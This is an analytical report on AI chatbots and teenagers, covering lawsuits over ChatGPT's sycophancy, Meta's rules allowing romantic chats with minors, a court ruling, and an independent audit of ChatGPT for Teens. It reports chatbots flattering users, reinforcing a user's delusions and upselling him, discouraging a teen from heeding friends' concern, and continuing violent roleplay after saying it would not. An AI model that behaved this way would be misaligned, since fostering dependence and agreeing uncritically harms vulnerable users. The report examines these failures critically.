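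In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Users protested again, although this time, unlike in August, the company had told them in advance. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, and estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, the number would be about 800,000. Like Character.AI's ban on minors, the retirement took something away from a small share of the company's users.

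### What the lawsuits allege about engagement

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork the previous September. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to deepen dependence and prolong conversations, citing its memory turned on by default, human-like language, constant validation and invitations to keep talking. By March 2025, the Raines say, Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day.

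The 25 April update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because he died two weeks before its release. He had used earlier versions of GPT-4o, perhaps including the late March version that Altman also considered too sycophantic.

The Raines also allege that in 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse discussions of self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, because refusals reduced engagement. The motive is hard to establish from the change alone. A flat refusal can leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to, so a company might want its chatbot to keep talking for safety reasons. Internal messages from the time would be much better evidence of what OpenAI intended.

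The Raines' argument about long conversations is stronger. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some safeguards might not work in longer conversations. The Raines cite OpenAI's own test results, in which GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts but only 73.5% in longer exchanges. The second test may also have been harder in other ways. But if length weakens the safeguards, a design that prolongs conversations also makes them less safe, even if no one intended it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

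In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it in order to keep them talking. The state argues that longer use gives OpenAI more training data, leads users to buy more expensive subscriptions and raises the company's market value. Its main example is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a major mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

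The case shows how flattery can lead to a sale, but not that OpenAI planned it. Florida calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate users. OpenAI quickly withdrew HH, which is evidence against a plan to flatter users as much as possible. It is weaker evidence against a plan to flatter them mildly, because the version OpenAI restored still did that.

Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate to win trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Arizona also alleges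 that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company citing its parental controls and break reminders and asking for industry-wide rules. This answers the charge that it protects teenagers too little, but not the charge that it benefits from ChatGPT agreeing too much with users. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that the incidents in the complaints may all predate the teenage version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August. The states doubt that this version is any safer.

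### Whether ChatGPT's business rewards flattery

ChatGPT has a limited free version and several subscription tiers that offer more computing power. In OpenAI's defence, subscriptions give the company a reason to make ChatGPT useful. Someone who pays for help with code will cancel if the code doesn't work, however much praise comes with it. Long conversations also raise OpenAI's computing costs, as they did Character.AI's, so on this view the company does best when people get what they need quickly and renew.

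OpenAI says that it does not aim for time spent. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but a return rate counts a student who comes back because yesterday's explanation was clear the same as one who can no longer start an essay alone. Among the young Americans who described themselves as dependent on AI, frequent returns were more typical than long sessions. A company can therefore ignore time spent and still reward overreliance.

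Subscriptions also protect users from flattery only if they can recognise it. Users can see when code fails, but they may never learn that advice about a friend was one-sided. Participants in the experiments rated flattering advice as better. Public ridicule made OpenAI withdraw HH within days, so Cheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. Reputation seems to restrain obvious flattery, but subtler agreement may go unnoticed or even win subscribers.

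Advertising in ChatGPT can make additional use profitable. Suppose a reply costs 0.2 cents to produce, and one reply in ten carries an advert that earns 5 cents. A subscriber who sees no adverts and sends 100 extra messages costs the company 20 cents. A free user who sends 100 extra messages also costs 20 cents, but sees ten adverts that earn the company 50 cents, leaving a profit of 30 cents. These prices are invented, and the extra messages would still lose money if the adverts earned less than the replies cost.

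Some conversations are worth more to advertisers than others, though. A company that sells running shoes will pay more to reach someone comparing shoes than someone describing a breakup, and many advertisers would rather not appear beside a teenager's account of self-harm. The greater risk is indirect. If adverts make a larger and more active free audience valuable, the company will care more about return rates, and a model like HH will look better in an A/B test. Keeping adverts out of teenagers' accounts would remove the direct revenue from their extra messages, but the indirect pressure would remain if teenagers use a model the company has tuned to bring adults back.

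## Meta's AI characters: decisions about teenagers' access

In early 2024, some Meta employees pressed for controls that would let parents switch off the company's chatbots for their teenagers. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, two months after Reuters revealed internal rules that let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children. Court documents from a New Mexico case help show who refused the controls employees wanted in 2024, but contain much less about the reasons.

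Meta AI is the company's general-purpose assistant. Meta's AI characters have their own personalities and are closer to companion chatbots. Teenagers could chat with them on Instagram, where many already talk to their friends. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can gain from the time people spend in its apps even if a particular chat carries no adverts.

### The chatbot rules that Reuters revealed

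A document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" set the rules for Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, according to *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025). The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (The Decoder, 2025) gives two examples from the document: a chatbot describes an eight-year-old as a "work of art" and calls the child's body a "treasure".

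Meta's legal and policy staff had approved the standards, so the passages were not one engineer's mistake. It was less clear which individuals had approved them. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and final version by 19 September and asked who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect.

Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that the same standards let chatbots generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Neither has an obvious connection with keeping teenagers online, which suggests that Meta was permissive about chatbots in general. This is some evidence against the idea that the company wrote the passages on children to attract them. The document also can't show how often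 chatbots talked to children in the ways those passages allowed.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that the company withdrew the passages allowing romantic conversations with children after Reuters raised concerns. It is fairly clear that Reuters' questions prompted the withdrawal, since Meta's own staff had approved the passages.

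### Who wanted limits and who refused them

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for failing to protect minors from adults who harassed them on its platforms. Chatbots later became part of the case, and the state's filings about them became public in January 2026, shortly before the trial.

According to the filings, Meta's safety teams proposed limits on sexual conversations, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted looser ones. DZRH's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024. According to the summary, Zuckerberg thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex".

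Zuckerberg accepted some limits. He wanted to block sexually explicit chats with younger teenagers, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* quotes another limit, that adults should not be able to interact with "U18 AIs for romance purposes", meaning chatbots that play someone under 18.

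The other disagreement was about parental controls for chatbots. In March 2024, two employees wrote to each other that Zuckerberg had rejected the controls and that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s could use. The same Reuters report, carried by LexisNexis, quotes an employee saying they had "pushed hard for parental controls". Some other senior leaders also resisted an option to turn the chatbots off for teenagers, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Romance AI Companions Can Talk to Minors About Sex*.

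Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, warned that sexualised conversations could become teenagers' main use of the chatbots and cause a public backlash. His warning doesn't show how Zuckerberg viewed that possibility. A company that wanted as much use as possible might have considered such conversations a popular feature rather than a danger.

The filings give only one reason for Zuckerberg's position, "general principles of choice and non-censorship", and it comes from the discussion of sexual content, not from the messages about parental controls. According to the meeting summary, Meta should frame its "narrative" around these principles. That could describe what Zuckerberg believed, or how he wanted Meta to present a decision it had made for other reasons.

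All of this evidence is second-hand, because someone other than Zuckerberg summarised the meeting and the two employees were describing a decision he had made. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, objected that the state had chosen documents selectively and misrepresented how the company made decisions. He added that even these documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 chatbots for romantic purposes.

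The objection about selective quotation is reasonable, because a state suing a company will quote the messages that help its case. Stone's second point is also correct, but it answers only the charge that Zuckerberg wanted explicit chatbots for children, not the messages about parental controls or romance chatbots. Meta has the rest of the correspondence and could publish any of it that would make those messages look less damaging.

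### What the jury and the judge decided

The trial did not settle why Meta had refused the controls. The jurors had to decide whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms, not whether it should have given parents an off switch. In March 2026, they found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer-protection law 75,000 times, which came to $375 million at the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation.

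In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole, and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund. Of that, $420 million is for treating young people's mental-health problems.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) devotes one of its 79 numbered findings of fact to chatbots. That finding cites an expert's testimony on how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and on the dangers to users under 18. None of the findings deals with who rejected parental controls for chatbots.

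New Mexico had asked the judge to bar chatbots from romantic or sexual conversations with minors. His decree includes safeguards for AI chatbots and will last five years, Hay, Knauth and Jones reported for Reuters. But the measures cover only children in New Mexico, Meta has no deadline to introduce them, and the company plans to appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

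Although the judge had ruled against Meta, he refused to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, two features that keep people watching. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him explaining that such an order might damage Meta's competitiveness too much and conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

Later that month, Meta settled with 51 other attorneys general for $18 billion. In *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, Torrez told Gioino (2026) that the deal did not go as far as what New Mexico had already won. The main terms Meta (2026) lists apply to its apps in general and include daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, night-time blocks by default, and muted notifications during school hours.

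### When each safeguard arrived

The table lists Meta's chatbot safeguards for teenagers. New Mexico's lawsuit began before all of the dated changes, so the last column lists other events that preceded each one.

| Date | Safeguard | Before or after publicity or legal action |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Parents can see whether a teenager chats with AI on Instagram | Unclear; Meta says parents have "long" had this |
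| August 2025 | Meta withdraws the rules allowing romantic talk with children | After Reuters asked about them, before its report |
| Soon afterwards | Chatbots stop discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers | After the Reuters report |
| October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls for AI characters | After the report, the Senate demand and the start of the FTC's inquiry |
| January 2026 | Meta pauses teenagers' access to AI characters | After all of these, but a week before the chatbot filings became public |
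| July 2026 | Meta announces alerts to parents if chats suggest a risk of suicide | After the jury's verdict, before the judge's ruling |
| October 2026 | Parents can see the topics of chats in the Meta AI app and restrict its use | After the ruling and the settlement |

Nearly everything on the list came after publicity, legal action or both. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems that outside pressure prompted the changes, because from August 2025 onward news reports, official demands and court dates came so often that almost any new safeguard would have followed one of them. Meta might have planned some of these features much earlier.

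Meta's reasons for the January pause are hard to infer from the order of events. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes Meta's explanation that it was keeping its promise of parental controls and would pause access "until the updated version is ready". The pause came before the filings made headlines, which seems to support this explanation. But Meta was a party to the case and probably knew what the documents contained before the public did. The trial was also about to start, and Character.AI had closed its open-ended chats to minors two months earlier.

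About 19 months passed between the messages about rejected parental controls and Meta's announcement that it would build them. New knowledge of the danger is unlikely to explain the change, because Meta's staff had already identified the risk and suggested a remedy in early 2024. Public and political pressure had grown a great deal in the meantime. Teenagers' use of chatbots had probably grown too, which would have made controls more worthwhile even without the scandal.

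### Commercial pressure and other motives

There is good evidence that Meta cared about teenagers' engagement in its other products. The court cites an internal presentation from 2020 in which arrows lead from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. Another, from 2023, states that "[t]een ranking" (how Meta chooses what teenagers see) "is especially driven by engagement terms". Meta therefore probably also considered engagement when it designed chatbots for teenagers.

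Still, neither presentation is about chatbots, and the published messages about parental controls don't mention use, revenue or competitors. These documents support the view that commercial pressure played a part, but they don't show how large a part.

A belief in user choice explains Zuckerberg's wish to let adults talk about sex with a chatbot better than it explains the refusal of parental controls, because an off switch gives parents a choice they would not otherwise have. Meta could have argued that teenagers deserve privacy and choices of their own, or that few parents would use the controls, but the published messages contain no such argument.

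Political pressure may also have helped keep permissive rules in place. The Decoder reports that Meta was responding to complaints about "woke AI" in 2025 and hired a right-wing activist to help. That was more than a year after the February 2024 meeting, so it can't explain what Zuckerberg said there.

Better evidence would be an internal estimate of how much an off switch would reduce use, and a record of whether executives discussed it. Comparing the safeguards Meta accepted with those it refused would also help. Commercial motives would be the more likely explanation if Meta readily accepted safeguards that barely affected use and refused those that reduced it, while a general dislike of restrictions would fit better if it refused both kinds.

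Meta's statement about the settlement is just as hard to interpret. The company called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, saying that the protections would be "truly effective" only if they did. Teenagers who reach a limit on Instagram may move to TikTok, which would make the limit less protective. Meta would also lose their attention to a competitor, so it has both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the request.

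### What teenagers can use now

Teenagers can use the Meta AI assistant, with limits on what it will discuss. According to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026), parents who supervise a teenager's account can see which topics come up but not the conversations themselves. *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the tools are available worldwide and let parents restrict what teenagers do in the app.

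Showing parents only the topics of a teenager's chats is a reasonable compromise between oversight and privacy, although a broad label could hide a lot. A parent who saw only "health" wouldn't know whether the chat was about biology homework or advice on skipping meals. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) describes alerts meant for the most urgent cases, when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide.

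The status of the AI characters is less clear. Meta paused teenagers' access worldwide and gave no end date, and the tools it introduced in October 2026 are for the Meta AI app. If Meta restores access, the promised controls will matter most for teenagers who rely emotionally on a character. A parent who suddenly switches off that character could cause the distress that users of other companion services have described.

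Muse, Meta's newest AI product, is only for adults. It is an agent, meaning it can act for the user as well as answer questions. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that it can send emails, book travel and work toward long-term goals such as a year's exercise plan, and that people can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, at first only in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas".

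With Muse, Meta set the age limit at launch instead of adding it after a scandal. Meta may have learned from its AI characters, but an agent that shops and fills in forms also raises legal problems about contracts and payments when the user is 15. Child-safety experts are still worried about Muse, according to TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* A teenager who passed as an adult, as some may have done on Character.AI, could hand over schoolwork, plans and messages to an agent that Meta designed for adults.

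## ChatGPT for Teens: the safeguards and an independent audit

Meta restricted its new agent to adults, but OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT with extra safeguards. ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, is the same chatbot with different settings, instructions and reminders. It applies automatically to accounts that OpenAI believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. An independent audit, which scored ChatGPT's replies to a set of prompts, followed seven weeks after the launch. The audit, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. ChatGPT reliably refused sexual roleplay, but it still did teenagers' homework for them, often talked like a friend and rarely alerted parents to a crisis.

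### From study mode to a teenage version

OpenAI assembled much of the teenage version from features it had released over the previous year. The first, in July 2025, was Study mode, a tutoring setting built with college students in mind. Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) reports that users could switch it on and off during a conversation. A few days later, OpenAI added break reminders for users of all ages, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025).

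OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, a month after the Raine family sued. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can change certain settings and receive an alert if trained staff see signs of acute distress (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025). In December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the Under-18 Principles, under which the model should put teenagers' safety first, encourage offline relationships, treat teenagers as neither children nor adults, and be open about what to expect. OpenAI added age prediction in January 2026.

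The August launch added homework reminders, Study Hours (times when new chats start in Study mode) and alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also promised that ChatGPT would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

The table shows how much freedom each safeguard leaves the teenager and a linked parent. It draws on OpenAI's announcements and two of its help pages, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and *Using study mode in ChatGPT*.

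| Safeguard | For the teenager | For a linked parent |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18 Principles | A lock, if the model obeys them | The same |
| Sensitive-content filter | A lock | A default the parent can switch off |
| Study mode | Optional | Can schedule it through Study Hours |
| Study Hours | A default the teenager can leave | Off until the parent sets them |
| Quiet Hours (no access to ChatGPT) | A lock, if a parent sets them | Off until the parent sets them |
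| Homework reminders | A suggestion | No control |
| Break reminders | A suggestion | No control |
| Crisis alerts | Active only while accounts are linked | A default, on after linking |
| Age prediction | Automatic | No control |

Parental controls work only while the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. Either of them can end the link at any time, though the parent is notified if the teenager does. Teenagers can also use ChatGPT for Teens without linking accounts, in which case nobody receives alerts and they set their own Study Hours and Quiet Hours. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, warned at launch that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. They wanted to know how many families had linked their accounts, which OpenAI did not say in its announcement.

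### How the auditors tested it

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before the launch and half after. From 13 July to 17 August, its testers used paid accounts registered to a 13-year-old with a linked parent and to a 17-year-old without one. From 25 August to 28 September, they repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts in the new teen mode. They added free accounts, other ages between 13 and 17, and accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

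Before the mental-health tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of the 390 prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers then recorded whether each reply named a hotline, referred the teenager to a particular kind of professional, pointed to a general medical resource or encouraged them to tell a trusted adult. At least three experts also judged the quality of the replies to each prompt.

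The auditors acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so they can't attribute every difference to teen mode. They also did not calculate how often their scorers agreed, which matters little for counting hotlines but more for judging whether a reply sounds like a friend. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and nobody tested voice mode, image generation, group chats or the settings for style and tone. The last omission is unfortunate because Torney and Radesky found that teenagers could make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic.

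Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk on two of its eight principles, a high risk on four and a moderate risk on two. The overall rating is not an average of these. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out a grid that combines how serious a harm is with how likely it is. A severe harm counts as an unacceptable risk even if it is infrequent, and as a high risk even if it is unlikely. ChatGPT's failure to refer enough teenagers in a crisis to help was therefore sufficient to produce the worst rating, regardless of how it handled homework.

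The institute takes money from companies whose products it evaluates. OpenAI is among Common Sense Media's funders, according to an Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute says it has complete editorial independence, and OpenAI could correct facts in a draft but not change the findings. Funding from OpenAI would more likely soften a verdict than harden it, but Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter protection of children, and a harsh verdict helps those campaigns. Because either interest could influence the labels the institute assigns, its counts are more informative.

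### Homework reminders and finished homework

The testers asked ChatGPT to complete an eighth-grade problem set on Pythagoras' theorem and a high-school history writing task. They made 40 attempts on each of two accounts. Before the launch, ChatGPT completed about 80% of the assignments. Afterwards, with Study mode off, it showed a reminder suggesting Study mode in 91% of attempts but still completed all 80 assignments.

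The number of unfinished assignments fell from about 16 to none, a change too large to be due to chance. But the audit used only two tasks, so it can't show how often ChatGPT would complete a chemistry report or a French translation. The increase in completed assignments may also have come from a more capable or compliant model rather than from teen mode. The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026), an opinion column, likewise reports that the new version still does a user's homework.

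The testers always wanted the finished work, so they could not measure how many real teenagers would accept the reminder's suggestion to switch to Study mode. By a rough calculation, at least 22% of those who see the reminder would have to switch for ChatGPT for Teens to do no more homework than the version it replaced. Before the launch, ChatGPT left about 20 of every 100 assignments unfinished. It now finishes all of them if the teenager persists, but it shows a reminder in about 91 of every 100 attempts, and 22% of 91 is about 20.

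This calculation gives the old version too much credit, because some pupils who got an unfinished assignment probably asked again. But 22% may still be hard to reach, because students in the search-engine trial relied more on standard ChatGPT than on the guided version. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often teenagers accept the suggestion.

Even in Study mode, ChatGPT often gave testers the option to see the answer. It did so in 43% of replies on the 13-year-old's account, which had Study Hours on, and in 90% on the 17-year-old's. If testers didn't choose that option, ChatGPT usually guided them through the work. If they did choose it, ChatGPT occasionally still refused to complete the assignment. Study mode can therefore help a teenager who wants to learn, but it will rarely stop one who is rushing to finish an assignment from getting the answer.

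Testers could also leave Study mode during the hours a parent had set, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI intended users to be able to leave the mode. The company said it had consulted education experts and teenagers and preferred a flexible arrangement to a hard lock. Its help pages accurately describe Study Hours as setting how new chats start. The auditors' complaint is therefore partly about the design and partly about what a parent would expect from the name "Study Hours".

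OpenAI has good educational and commercial reasons to allow flexibility instead of imposing a lock. A pupil who tires of a tutor's questions, as some did in the British trial, may switch to a competitor's chatbot.

But a stricter version is technically possible. OpenAI lets administrators of some school and university accounts require Study mode, which removes the control for choosing it. The company could give parents the same option. A parent whose 13-year-old copies every answer might want to require Study mode, while a parent whose 17-year-old already studies well might prefer to make it only the default.

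The auditors counted completed assignments but did not report how many were correct. Neither the audit nor OpenAI's own trial measured how much pupils lose by leaving Study mode. Torney and Radesky noticed that one of OpenAI's example visualisations got the ideal gas law wrong, a mistake that a pupil new to the law would probably miss.

### Friend-like replies and rare break reminders

The testers ran 168 prompts on a 13-year-old's and a 17-year-old's account, before and after the launch, to see whether ChatGPT still behaved like a friend. Most of the later replies showed the same behaviour as the earlier ones, and several were nearly word for word the same. ChatGPT named a favourite colour, said what it was "especially into doing with people" and described imaginary fears. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You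 don't have to stop talking to me."

These examples differ in seriousness. Claiming a favourite colour is a small pretence, and when asked directly, ChatGPT admits that it has no feelings. The auditors also object to phrases such as "that sounds upsetting", which most people would accept as ordinary sympathy. Removing all such phrases could make ChatGPT needlessly stiff.

The reply about the worried friends is worse, because it discourages the teenager from acting on a sensible warning. When testers described danger from another person, such as an aggressive brother, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult. It rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. The auditors do not say what share of the 168 prompts brought friend-like replies, so we can't tell from the examples how common each kind was.

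ChatGPT refused every prompt for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It also turned down a tester who confessed to a crush, but offered to keep chatting in a friendly way. It was less consistent with subtler prompts, sometimes answering as if it were the teenager's partner. It also continued some violent scenes after saying it would not, contrary to the updated Under-18 Principles.

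Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat, not on total time spent with ChatGPT, so a teenager who starts a new chat for every question might use it all evening without seeing one.

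Quiet Hours work better because they close ChatGPT completely. Testers could not open a chat during the hours a parent had blocked, although they found one way around the schedule. Quiet Hours also suggest that OpenAI is willing to offer some safeguards that reduce use. But they are off by default, so they reduce use only in families that look for them.

### What ChatGPT tells a teenager in crisis

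ChatGPT generally did not give testers instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The clinical reviewers found much of its advice sound. When a tester posed as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, ChatGPT identified signs of physical danger, refused to help her hide her behaviour and repeatedly told her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

The auditors were more critical of how often ChatGPT directed teenagers to outside help. The table compares the replies to the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. The last column gives an estimate of how large a change, in percentage points, could easily arise by chance.

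| The reply included | Before launch | After launch | Change | Margin for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | -10 | 9 |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% | -10 | 9 |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% | -9 | 10 |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% | -3 | 8 |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 | 6 |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | -10 | 7 |

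Chance matters because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time. The margins come from the standard formula for comparing two percentages, p₁ and p₂, each based on n replies:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For hotlines, this gives 1.96 × √[(0.33 × 0.67 + 0.23 × 0.77)/201], or 8.7 percentage points. The 10-point fall is slightly larger, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The same is true of the falls in referrals to professionals and in urgent wording, and of the rise in replies that mentioned a trusted adult. The fall in general medical resources is borderline. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies and could easily be chance.

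These margins are rough. The true margins are probably narrower because both periods used the same prompts, and some prompts nearly always get a reply that mentions a hotline. But some prompts belonged to the same conversation and probably got similar replies, which makes the margins wider. With six comparisons, one of the four clear changes might be due to chance.

The audit's headline finding is that ChatGPT missed 26% of warranted referrals after teen mode launched, but it had already missed 23% before the launch. In both periods, 88% of replies on suicide and self-harm included some resource, below the auditors' threshold of 95%. OpenAI did not fix this weakness, but the audit does not show that teen mode made it worse.

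The results for particular topics changed much more. After the launch, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression prompts and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The opposite changes suggest that OpenAI altered when ChatGPT offers a hotline, through new instructions or a new model, and did not just make it less likely to offer one.

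According to Fried, OpenAI replied that, in its larger-scale data, ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to under-18s during the same period. Both results could be correct, since the total could rise because more teenagers used ChatGPT or because hotlines appeared more often in conversations about drugs. To answer the auditors, OpenAI would need to publish the share of crisis conversations that included a hotline, broken down by topic.

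More referrals would not always be better. The experts judged that none of the 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered some kind of resource in 27 of the replies. Although suggesting a doctor to someone who asks about ADHD is often sensible, teenagers who see the same advice under every answer may start to ignore it, even when they need it.

The later replies were about half as long but harder to read. On the matched mental-health prompts, the average reading level rose from grade 8.1 to 9.7 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

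grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The formula exaggerates the difficulty of short medical advice. "Tell your paediatrician immediately" has four words and 12 syllables, so it scores above grade 21, although most 13-year-olds would understand it. But some replies really were difficult, with terms such as "phantosmia" and "compensatory running". Shorter replies with simpler words would be an easy improvement.

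The share of replies to the 201 prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all before the launch to 13% after it. The earlier questions were often checks on whether the teenager was safe or feeling faint. Fewer questions could shorten conversations, which might be welcome in other settings, but in a crisis questions help establish how urgent the danger is. Many replies after the launch still ended with an offer to continue, such as "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

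In one simulated crisis, the teenager had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT also interrupted that conversation to ask which of two replies they preferred. Similar feedback helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. A teenager losing touch with reality may well prefer the reply that agrees with them, which gives OpenAI a strong reason, besides avoiding the interruption, to exclude such conversations from its comparisons.

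In another conversation, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then said it had been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult but deleted the details from its memory. The auditors call this a breach of the rule against helping minors hide symptoms from caregivers. That is debatable, because parents cannot see ChatGPT's memory. The stronger objection is that, without those details, ChatGPT might miss a warning sign in the teenager's next conversation.

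### Alerts that did not reach parents

OpenAI tells parents that crisis alerts are limited and may miss some problems. Trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and eating disorders before the company sends an alert, which it aims to do within an hour.

The testers opened more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each to a parent to find out what triggers a parental alert. They posed as four invented teenagers, each in a crisis involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, and made the danger explicit from the first few exchanges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert.

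OpenAI replied that newly linked accounts need about three hours before alerts can work. ABC News quotes the company as saying most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the controls were active. The auditors checked their accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by their conclusions. OpenAI has since updated its guidance to tell parents that alerts may take "up to a few hours" to become available.

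Only the accounts linked for longer matter here, but the auditors did not publish how many there were. If there were five, and ChatGPT alerted parents after half of all such conversations, it would fail all five times only about 3% of the time. If it alerted them after a fifth, this would happen about a third of the time. A few properly linked accounts would therefore be enough to show that alerts are not dependable, but not how often they fail.

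The delay is itself a problem, because a worried parent may link the accounts the evening they notice something wrong and would reasonably assume that alerts work from then on. A clear notice saying when alerts become active would help.

Alerts did arrive during the longer tests. Before the launch, testing on one account used 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource, and produced two alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, testing on another account used 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a resource, and also produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. One was about disordered eating, for which OpenAI had introduced alerts only on 10 September. Neither alert showed when the conversation had taken place.

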